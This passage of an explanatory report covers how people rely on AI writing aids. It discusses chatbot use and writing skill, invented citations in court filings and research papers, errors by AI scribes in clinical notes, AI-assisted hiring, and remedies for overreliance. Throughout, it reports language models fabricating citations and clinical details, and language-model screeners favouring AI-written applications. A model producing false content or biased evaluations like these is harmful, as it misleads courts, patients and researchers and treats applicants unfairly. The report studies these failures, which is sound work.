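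Whether regular use weakens people's own writing is much less certain. The best-known study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with a chatbot, a search engine or no tools. Chatbot users showed weaker connectivity between brain regions and less mental engagement. After the first session, most of them couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just written. The paper describes the harm as "cognitive debt".

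That term goes further than the study's evidence. Weaker connectivity while a chatbot does part of the work may mean only that the person is doing less at that moment, and people remember less of sentences they didn't compose. A lasting loss of skill should show up when chatbot users write without help. The study tested this in a fourth session, but only 18 people took part, and some of them were switching from no tools to the chatbot.

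*Borrowed or kept?* measured unaided writing in a larger experiment. Everyone first wrote an essay without AI. One group then wrote without AI again, another produced their own ideas before using it, and a third mostly adopted its text, after which everyone wrote without AI. Scores on a seven-point scale barely changed in the group that never used AI (−0.02), rose slightly in the group that started with their own ideas (+0.17), and fell by 0.49 in the group that adopted the AI's text.

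The third group also had less practice than the others, because its members mostly hadn't written an essay themselves in the middle phase. Lack of practice alone doesn't easily explain why they did worse than in their first essays, but they may have become used to making less effort. The main analysis covers only 659 of the 900 people the researchers assigned to groups, so dropouts could have affected the comparison. And because the final essay came right after the AI task, the drop could be a brief lapse in effort rather than a loss of skill.

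## What happens when people do not check what a writing aid wrote?

Judges, doctors and researchers act on what other people write, so an error that a writer misses can cause someone else to lose a lawsuit or get the wrong treatment. Many of the documented errors are hallucinations, meaning false content that a language model produces in the same form as true content, such as a citation to a court case that doesn't exist.

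### Court filings and court orders

In January 2026, a senior partner at a Delaware law firm signed a brief that he had partly drafted and condensed with AI. He chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was piloting a tool that the firm had not approved for general use, according to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026). He relied on a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, and filed the brief without reading the cited decisions.

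The brief contained invented quotations and false descriptions of cases. In one example from the judge's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the brief cited a 2002 decision for the principle that people who manage an organisation's affairs almost always share its financial interests. That decision was about someone spending company money on himself and doesn't contain the principle. The partner insisted that the cited cases were real. If so, looking up their names would not have exposed the problem, and someone would have had to read each decision.

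The opposing lawyers found the errors within five days. The partner's corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. In November the judge fined him $2,500, which he had to pay personally, and spared the firm because it had a clear AI policy and had trained its staff. His clients won the dispute that the brief addressed.

A lawyer's failure to check citations can harm the client. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. He then filed more false citations while the court was looking into the first ones. The judge entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a ruling on the merits. The judge later ordered the lawyer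 to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

Courts also issue AI-drafted text without checking it. In Mississippi, a law clerk used AI to draft a federal judge's temporary order against the state's limits on teaching about diversity in public schools. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the order cited a nonexistent appeal decision, made up passages of the legislation and relied on statements from people who don't exist. The judge called the errors "clerical" and said the draft should never have gone on the record. In October 2026 an appeals court cancelled the injunction he had granted and moved the case to another judge. The people challenging the law lost their protection, although they had not written the order. The AI errors were not the only reason for the decision, since the appeals court also accused the judge of manipulating the law.

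### What a count of court cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. It listed 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on made-up material. It therefore leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or that a court ignored. It covers the United States best because American court records are easier to search. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that LawDistrict, which sells legal forms, found that 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves.

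The count can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain falsehoods, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Charlotin recorded 376 cases for the third quarter of 2026. If lawyers and litigants had used AI for 100,000 filings that quarter, courts would have caught about one in 270, or about one in 2,700 if the total were a million. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered", but this judgement depends on the same unknown total.

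It is not even clear whether the number of cases is rising or falling. Legal Reader describes the problem as accelerating, because American courts had 574 cases in the first half of 2026 and only 526 in all of 2025. Robert describes a worldwide decline, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. They could both be right if the number peaked early in 2026, well above the previous year's level.

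Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. His database held 1,455 cases in mid-May. If he dates cases by decision and the second quarter's cases were evenly spread, the November figures imply that courts had decided about 1,630 by that date and that he added about 175 of them late. The third quarter's total will probably grow too.

### Invented references in research papers

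Researchers can calculate how often academic references are hallucinated, because they can count all the references in a set of papers and check whether each cited work exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, did this for 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. They searched for each title in two large databases of academic work, then looked up most of the unmatched titles in Google Scholar. Some titles had no match even before ChatGPT, because of garbled text or obscure sources. The researchers treated that earlier share as ordinary error and counted only the later excess as hallucinated.

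By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers, and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive of working papers in law, social science and the humanities. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued through December.

A second audit, by Maxim Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, also covered about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central. It found 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the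 first seven weeks of 2026.

Both audits found that the sharp rise began in mid-2024, but their estimates of its size differ greatly. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what the *Lancet* team found in more than three years. Different methods probably explain much of the gap. Practical Neurology notes that the *Lancet* team left out references without a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper often won't have, and did not measure how many fakes it missed. Its total is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high if authors have begun citing more real sources that the databases don't cover, or too low because it counts only invented titles. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a hand-checked study of computing education papers, found 30 false references in 14 papers, and some of them combined a real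 title with the wrong authors.

Neither audit proves that AI wrote any particular reference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) points out that businesses selling fake papers or deliberate manipulation could explain some of the *Lancet* team's cases. But Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use, which makes AI the most likely main cause.

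Authors should have caught these references first, then the archives' moderators, and finally journal editors and reviewers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv, a large preprint archive, got past its moderators, who don't systematically audit reference lists. They also compared 2,241 biology preprints with their published versions and found that 85% of the nonexistent references remained in the published versions.

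People who leave fake citations in their papers rarely face the consequences. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected. Later researchers may waste time looking for the nonexistent works, or may be misled when they check them. Google Scholar now lists a growing number of these works because other papers have cited them, so a quick search can make a fake seem real.

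Zhao and colleagues' data suggest that experts are less likely to be fooled, although Fortune (2026) claims otherwise. Senior authors on papers with invented references had published between 27% and 73% less than those on comparable papers, depending on the archive. Larger teams also had lower rates of invented references. But knowing about AI is apparently not enough to prevent them. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers at three major conferences on language technology. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). A researcher who builds language models may still not know the literature well enough to notice an invented title.

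### Errors in clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts a note for the patient's record, and the doctor reviews and signs the draft. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied one such tool at a Californian health system in July and August 2024. Thirty-one doctors used it for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts, usually within hours of the visit. They rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

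| Type of error | Drafts with this error | Drafts where it risked serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Added something nobody had said | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Included or misattributed something said in the visit | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Biased wording or selection | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that risked serious harm. One wrongly said a patient had diabetes, and another told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain. If the assessed drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 had an error this serious.

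These rates describe the drafts, and the study doesn't show how many errors stayed in the signed notes. Among 960 notes with editing data, doctors left 15% unchanged and changed a median of 9% of the words. Leaving a draft unchanged could be reasonable, since 68% of the assessed drafts had no reported problems. But Taylor and colleagues did not match errors with edits, so the unchanged notes may include some with dangerous errors. Doctors could also report only the errors they noticed, and an omission is easy to miss several hours after a visit. An uncorrected error could harm the patient, but the study did not track what happened to patients.

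The participants had volunteered to try the tool, and the results come from one product in 2024. Other studies report hallucination rates of only 1% to 3%. *Beyond human ears* explains that some researchers count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions and inconsistencies, so a hospital can't compare two products by their published error rates unless the studies used the same definition.

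### Why checking fails

Suppose 1% of the references that a writing aid supplies are invented, and that errors are independent. The chance that all 20 references in a document are real is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one is invented is about 18%. The table applies the same calculation to the rates that Zhao and colleagues estimated.

| Where the references come from | Share invented | Chance of at least one in 20 |
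|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 5% |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 8% |
| Example | 1% | 18% |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 32% |

In practice, errors cluster, because some authors check their references and others don't. Fewer documents are therefore affected than the table suggests. The 4,046 fakes in the *Lancet* audit came from only 2,810 papers. If fakes that rare were spread at random, almost no paper would have had two. Most of the affected papers in the audit still had only one fake, while one of the computing education papers had seven.

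Checking 20 references takes an hour if a writer needs three minutes to find and open each source, and in the 1% example she will find nothing wrong in 82 documents out of 100. If she checks only five of the 20, chosen at random, she will miss a single fake 75% of the time. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that double-checking can use up the hours the tool saved.

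A writer who rarely finds an error also has less reason to keep looking. If 1% of references are fake, she would check 100 references, which takes five hours, for each fake she finds. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's model face the same trade-off and check less as their tool improves. There is little direct evidence of how far vigilance falls among people who use writing aids. Axios describes a March 2026 paper that found a different main reason service workers skipped checks: nobody was paying attention to the errors. But scrutiny doesn't always help. Scientific American reports that an Alabama lawyer, told that he had cited a made-up case, promised it wouldn't happen again and cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

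The dangerous errors also look like correct text. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) points out that invented references often combine real authors with made-up titles. In one early study, 18% of fake references included a link, against 5% of real ones. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes two errors by an AI scribe in a Dutch-language clinic. The scribe turned the name of a stomach drug into the Dutch word for "plant care", which any doctor would notice. It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in the note of a heart patient who had mentioned having had cancer. A tired doctor could easily miss the second error because it fits the patient's history.

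Sometimes the person checking can't see the error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12, including most or all of the mistakes in translating the patient's words. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would have no reason to correct those mistakes.

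People may also assume that someone or something else has done the checking. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that five lawyers in a patent case had signed filings with invented or misrepresented authorities that nobody had verified. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer who believed that her AI tool was connected to a legal database and checked its own citations. It did neither, and nonexistent authorities appeared in eight filings.

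### Newer models and tools that search

Newer models have invented fewer references in some tests. In a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 were fabricated, compared with 18% from GPT-4. But progress has been uneven, and *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a 2026 comparison of 13 models with rates from 14% to 95%. These rates are far higher than those in finished papers, partly because they cover unchecked model output and partly because most authors don't take all their references from a chatbot.

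A tool that searches a database can find real sources and still describe them wrongly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering.

Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the recent decline in court cases, but Zhao and colleagues found that invented references kept rising through 2025 despite better models and search. Both can be true because they cover different periods and the total also depends on how much people use the tools. If the error rate halved while authors took three times as many references from AI, the number of invented references would still rise by 50%.

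Software that looks up references automatically could remove many of the remaining fake ones. It would help less with real sources that a writing aid has misdescribed, which Zhao and colleagues consider more common in research papers and much harder to detect. In LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors in American court cases, 53% were citations to cases that don't exist, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A tool that cited only real cases could therefore still make almost half of these errors.

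## What happens to hiring when applicants and employers both use AI?

An employer may learn less about an applicant from an accurate, well-written cover letter drafted by AI than from a clumsier one the applicant wrote alone. Employers also use language models to read applications, so an applicant's chances may depend on which model each side uses. If many employers use the same screener, an applicant who scores poorly with one employer can score poorly with the others too.

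### Why a good letter tells an employer anything

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a qualification can help employers identify strong applicants even if it doesn't make anyone more productive. It has to be easier for strong applicants to get than for weak ones. Cover letters can work the same way. An experienced data scientist might need half an hour to write a letter that addresses the details of a data science job. Someone who knows little about the field might need a day, and most such people won't bother. A good letter therefore suggests a good applicant, but it no longer does if a chatbot can write one for either person in a minute.

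AI can also make letters more informative, depending on whom it helps most. Suppose a strong applicant's letters score 6 out of 10 on average and a weak applicant's score 4. Individual letters follow a bell curve around these averages, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| | Strong applicant's average | Weak applicant's average | Chance that the strong applicant's letter is better |
|---|---|---|---|
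| No AI | 6 | 4 | 83% |
| AI helps the weak applicant more | 7 | 6.5 | 59% |
| AI helps the strong applicant more | 8 | 5 | 92% |

Both letters improve in the second row, but an employer who picks the better one now does little better than a coin toss.

Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, turn this idea into a model. The quality of a letter is

s = a + e + g + ε

where a is the applicant's effort, e is her expertise, g is the lift she gets from AI and ε is luck. The employer sees only s but wants to know e. For AI to make employers more accurate, it usually has to help experts a lot more than non-experts. A small difference is not enough, because the lift also varies between people for reasons unrelated to expertise, and this variation makes letters harder to interpret.

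With the variances from one of the paper's illustrations, letters account for half of the variation in expertise when nobody has AI, but only a quarter if the amount AI improves a letter is unrelated to the applicant's expertise. The correlation between the two must exceed about 0.44 for letters to be more informative than they were without AI.

### Experiments with cover letters

Cowgill and colleagues tested the model in 2023 with 343 writers and 801 evaluators. About half the writers applied for jobs in data science or consulting, and the others pitched start-ups in retail or education. Each wrote about one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Evaluators with experience in the field read eight pitches each, knew which ones were written with ChatGPT, and estimated the chance that the writer had worked in that field.

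The paper reports that ChatGPT reduced evaluators' accuracy by 4% to 9%, but its data show more clearly that they became less certain. With ChatGPT, the share of estimates that were as close to the truth as the answer scale allowed fell from 22% to 19%, and the share that were as wrong as possible fell from 17% to 16%. The average squared error was 0.31 with ChatGPT and 0.30 without it, which is not a detectable difference. The 9% figure comes from the logarithm of the error, which is very sensitive to the loss of the most accurate estimates.

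If evaluators had given every writer a 50% chance of being an expert, they would have scored 0.25, which is better than they did with or without ChatGPT. The pitches contained some information about expertise, but the evaluators read too much into them. They were less naive about the AI, rating the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher without thinking their writers any more likely to be experts. They also said they would pay about $2 more for further evidence, such as a background check.

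ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts among writers from countries where English is not the main language. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that these experts knew the English terms of their field and could direct the chatbot better. Evaluators judged this group more accurately on the logarithmic measure when the writers used ChatGPT, but the evaluators' certainty did not clearly differ from the pattern for other writers. This is some evidence that AI can improve screening, though it rests on the weaker of the two measures.

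*Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports an experiment in which ChatGPT narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker applicants. In 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote cover letters to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT 3.5, and company recruiters graded all the letters without knowing that some students had access to it. Access raised the quality of the letters by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and weaker applicants gained most. With so few students, the average gain was significant only at the 10% level.

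Recruiters were not detectably more willing to interview the students who had ChatGPT. It most clearly improved the openings and closings of the letters, but the section on motivation mattered most for getting an interview. Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT doesn't improve that section, but they estimated a gain of 0.15 standard deviations, and the study was too small to tell whether that gain was real.

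The researchers then showed some of the letters to 401 other recruiters. They told some recruiters which letters had AI help and told the rest only that some did. Recruiters who knew which letters had AI help gave higher ratings to strong letters written without it and were more likely to invite their writers to an interview. Knowing how a letter was written can therefore restore part of its value as a signal. But applicants have a reason to lie if employers rely on them to disclose AI use.

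Wiles and colleagues found that algorithmic help with resumes improved the writing and increased hiring, according to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025). Abbas Nejad and colleagues suggest that such tools make applications clearer by correcting mistakes, whereas a chatbot can also write the content. A recruiter may learn more about a good programmer once spelling mistakes no longer distract from her experience. But the increase in hiring doesn't show that employers choose better workers, and some of the advantage could disappear if every applicant had the same help.

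Job posts are signals too, because an employer who puts effort into one is probably serious about hiring, but with AI a careful-looking post takes little effort. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Wiles and Horton in which both sides of a labour market had generative AI. The number of applications rose, but workers and jobs were no better matched.

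### A real market before and after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where workers compete for short jobs by submitting a price and a written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to mid-2024. A language model graded proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well the worker had tailored them to the job.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation better on this scale raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $25.67. Prices ranged from $30 to $250. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement helped only as much as a $14.85 price cut.

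Employers had good reason to pay less attention to proposals. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored proposals, and workers who wrote such proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024, tailoring no longer predicted the rating, although the time a worker spent on the application still did. Employers couldn't see that time. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

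Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal, yet this small effort was enough of a signal to separate better workers from worse ones.

The signal failed even though proposal scores varied more in 2024 than before ChatGPT, with a standard deviation of 4.6 instead of 3.0. Employers could still see which proposals were better tailored, but they could infer little from this about who would do the job well. An employer therefore can't tell whether letters are still informative just by noticing that some are better than others.

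Galdin and Silbert also estimate that, without written signals, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation based on data from before ChatGPT, not from observed hires. The simulated employers know only a worker's price and visible record, so they can't respond by setting a test task or holding an interview. They end up slightly better off, because lower wages more than make up for the weaker workers they hire. Workers as a group lose about 4% of their gains from the market.

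### Do language models favour their own writing?

The average number of applications for each job on Freelancer.com rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterward. An employer with that many applications may want a language model to read them, and the applicant's choice of writing aid could then affect the score the model gives.

Xu and colleagues took 2,245 resumes that people had written before language models were in wide use and had several models rewrite the short summary at the top of each. Each model then chose the stronger of its own summary and the human one, without seeing the rest of the resume.

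After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, such as length and tone, the researchers found that the five larger models favoured their own summaries over human ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. Each figure is the gap between two selection rates. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points means that it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and an equally good human one about 9% of the time. The adjustment may miss some of what makes a summary good, but the three models that the researchers checked against human judges also chose their own summaries when the judges preferred the human ones.

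Most of this "self-preference" seems to be a preference for AI writing in general. When the models compared their own summaries with another model's, the adjusted gaps were much smaller. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 16 points, LLaMA-3.3-70B showed little preference, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. None of these gaps was statistically significant when quality was measured by human judgements. An applicant would probably have gained more by using any of these chatbots than by guessing which one the employer used.

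Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. A model chose four resumes from a pool of ten, in which five had summaries written by people and five had summaries written by the model itself. Resumes with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. On average, they would take about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places, compared with two if the model had no preference. The effect was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

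The researchers tried to reduce the preference by telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, or by having two much smaller models vote alongside it.

| Model | Original gap | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 points | 61 points | 30 points |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79 points | 30 points | 23 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 points | 60 points | 29 points |

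Voting looks more effective, but some of the improvement could come from adding noise. Adding two voters who chose at random would halve GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 41, but it would also make the panel worse at recognising a stronger applicant. An employer who wants to use this method should therefore check that the panel still picks good resumes.

Comparing two summaries of the same career also makes a slight preference look large, because the summaries differ in nothing else. Pagan and colleagues gave models more information about each candidate. They had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw the candidate's CV as well as the letter, the largest self-preference was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost none. By comparison, well-suited candidates scored about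 2.25 points higher than moderately suited ones on their CVs alone.

Small differences still affected some candidates. In the worst combination of writing models and evaluator, about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates lost out to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter. Letters from two small models that run on an applicant's own computer did worst. But AI wrote every letter, so the study didn't test the preference for AI over human writing, the largest effect Xu and colleagues found.

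Abbas Nejad and colleagues report that ChatGPT gave higher scores to letters it had helped students write, which they describe as a bias. But human recruiters also graded those letters higher, so ChatGPT's scores may partly reflect better writing.

### When many employers use the same screener

Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that one applicant is rejected everywhere is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. If all ten follow one screener's verdict, the chance is one in two, although no employer rejects more people than before. The table adds cases in which the employers share a few screeners with independent verdicts.

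| Separate screeners among ten employers | Applicants rejected by all ten |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |

Ten good screeners should all reject someone without the required licence, so agreement between employers is not a fault in itself. It does harm when the verdict is wrong, because the applicant can't make up for the mistake by applying elsewhere. Shared bias does harm in the same way. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites research in which discrimination against Black applicants varied greatly between employers. An applicant whom one employer treats unfairly may therefore find a fairer one, unless both use the same biased screener.

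The best evidence from a deployed system comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, which covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, whose algorithms assess how applicants play a set of online games. On average, the algorithms did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently turned down 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 0.02%. That comparison is rough because rejection rates differ between positions, but the researchers also found that more people were rejected from every position they applied for than chance would produce.

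Some of the correlation came from the system's design. Several companies used the same model for some positions, and pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against her for most of a year. By contrast, an earlier study sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, and the rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

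The researchers calculated that at least one model would have recommended each of the pymetrics applicants if they had applied for every position. But applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring the rate of universal rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. The study doesn't measure whether the games predict job performance, so it can't show how many of the rejections were mistakes. It also counts "not recommended" as a rejection, although employers used the recommendations in different ways.

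Screeners from different suppliers may still rank applicants similarly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms' preferences had been random. Pagan and colleagues found an average rank correlation above 0.9 between their nine evaluators' scores for the same candidates. Some of this agreement is probably justified, because some resumes in the simulation may have suited no firm, and Pagan and colleagues deliberately mixed well-suited candidates with moderately suited ones.

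Counting interviews can also overstate the harm, because an applicant who passes ten screeners can still take only one job. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) therefore looks at who ends up employed. If ten firms with one vacancy each all prefer the same applicant, only one can hire that person. Ten people still get work, whether or not the firms share a ranking, as long as the other nine firms keep going down their lists until they fill the job. Fewer people get work if firms leave jobs open because nobody else passes the cut-off.

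The paper examines the philosopher Kathleen Creel's argument that people could reasonably reject a shared system that shuts them out everywhere, provided a feasible, low-cost alternative would reduce the exclusion and not just move it to other people. When the number of jobs is fixed, using separate screeners may only change who goes without a job. But over many rounds of hiring, separate screeners would spread the rejections more widely, while a single screener could leave the same people out of work each time.

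## What helps people rely on these tools appropriately?

Applicants can do little about a screener's mistakes, so most proposed remedies target the people and organisations that use the tool. A remedy works if it reduces overreliance without increasing underreliance and makes final decisions more accurate. Reducing overreliance alone isn't enough, because people could do that by ignoring every recommendation, including the correct ones. Few of the remedies researchers have tested meet this standard.

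### Three ways of presenting a chatbot's advice

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in each of two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers chose the advice so that it was right on about half of the logic questions.

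The first group saw ordinary advice with a short explanation. The second group saw advice that ended with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. The third group saw advice with the words the model had been unsure about highlighted in red and pink. The fourth group saw only the reasoning and had to work out the answer themselves.

The table shows how often people followed advice that would have improved their answer, and how often they resisted advice that wouldn't have. For the jars, people count as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it.

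| Advice | Logic: followed helpful advice | Logic: resisted unhelpful advice | Jars: followed helpful advice | Jars: resisted unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 80% | 39% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 74% | 47% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 80% | 42% |
| Without the answer | 58% | 63% | 45% | 55% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and leaving out the answer both made people significantly better at resisting unhelpful advice. People also followed helpful advice less often, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer improved how people handled both kinds of advice. It raised the combined score by a just significant amount (p = 0.04), but the researchers made 36 comparisons without correcting for the number, and the disclaimer didn't produce the same improvement on the jars.

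None of the remedies significantly changed final accuracy on either task. One reason may be that Bo and colleagues also count swapping one wrong answer for another as overreliance, which doesn't affect accuracy. Only 36% of first answers to the logic questions were right, so many such swaps were possible. Across all groups, 46% of final answers were right, compared with 62% if people had always known whether to believe themselves or the chatbot.

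### How an explanation can make wrong advice convincing

An explanation should help people spot bad advice, but it can also make bad advice look reliable. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues call this the "white-box paradox" in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. A language model can write fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and a reader who can't check the reasons may trust the answer just because it comes with them.

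An explanation can help people judge whether advice is right only if it tends to be less convincing when the advice is wrong. Suppose a screener is right about 75% of resumes, and a recruiter finds its reasons convincing for 90% of its right recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. When the reasons convince her, the chance that the recommendation is right rises only from 75% to 77%. If she found the reasons convincing for just 30% of the wrong recommendations, it would rise to 90%, though she may feel equally sure in both cases.

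Poor explanations can also cause underreliance. Fregosi and colleagues cite earlier work in which misleading explanations made people wary of a tool and led them to reject even its correct advice.

Some explanations of a tool's advice make little difference to how people use it. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic problems and advice that was right two-thirds of the time. For about half the participants, the software highlighted the parts of the text that had most influenced the advice. The highlights had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy, and only 28% of those who saw them described them as helpful or very helpful.

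Bo and colleagues argue that a good remedy helps people verify advice, even if it doesn't make the whole system transparent. If a screener lists an applicant as having five years of database experience, it could also show the resume lines that list those jobs, which a recruiter can check in seconds. She can't check a paragraph about the applicant's leadership potential that way.

### Displayed confidence

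Accuracy labels mainly help people choose between tools, because they show a tool's average performance. A confidence label applies to a single output, so it could help users decide which outputs to doubt, but only if correct outputs tend to get higher confidence ratings than incorrect ones.

Fregosi and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, then showed them advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence and let them revise their answers. The researchers scripted the advice to be right half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after people saw advice with a fitting label (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), but by only 2 points when the label was misleading. People usually rejected right advice labelled low confidence, and a high-confidence label made them more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one.

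The 20-point gain overstates what a real tool could achieve, because on those puzzles the label always showed whether the advice was right. Even a tool with well-calibrated confidence, whose "80% sure" answers are right 80% of the time, gets one in five of those answers wrong. The experiment also had no group that saw advice without labels, so it can't show whether the labels themselves helped.

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 135 people to identify objects in distorted images with help from one of three AI classifiers. Showing the classifier's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% when the classifier was more accurate than people and lowered them by 23% when it was less accurate. It made no significant difference when the two were about equally accurate.

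The worst classifier's confidence also matched its accuracy least well, so the misleading confidence may have caused the harm. But people who saw confidence levels also saw several possible answers shaded by likelihood, while the others saw only the top answer.

Highlighted words, like those in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, are harder to interpret than a label because the highlighting shows how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely the claim is to be true. A model could give every word in a false sentence a high probability. It could also give "large" a lower probability in a true sentence because "big" would fit just as well.

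### Deciding first and adding effort

Recording an answer before seeing the advice may itself reduce overreliance. Most experiments on remedies can't test this because every participant records one. One exception is an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which He and colleagues describe. It tested three ways to make people think before accepting advice: having them decide first, making them wait for the advice, and showing it only if they asked. These measures reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did.

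That result meets only part of the standard because it doesn't show whether people also rejected more good advice. The physician study described earlier is more encouraging because diagnoses were most accurate when physicians received the AI's advice after making their own first diagnosis.

Extra effort can make people less likely to follow good advice as well as bad. When Bo and colleagues left the final sum out of the advice about the jars, people followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often, 45% of the time, so they did no better than chance at telling the two apart. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first estimate, as people who saw the sum.

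A recruiter who decides first, reading all 400 resumes before she sees any scores, loses the time the screener was supposed to save. If she does this only for the 40 applicants the screener passes, she may choose better among them, but that won't help the 360 it rejects. An employer could instead have recruiters decide first on a random sample of applications, which would also provide data on how well the recruiters judge applicants.

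### Tutorials and training

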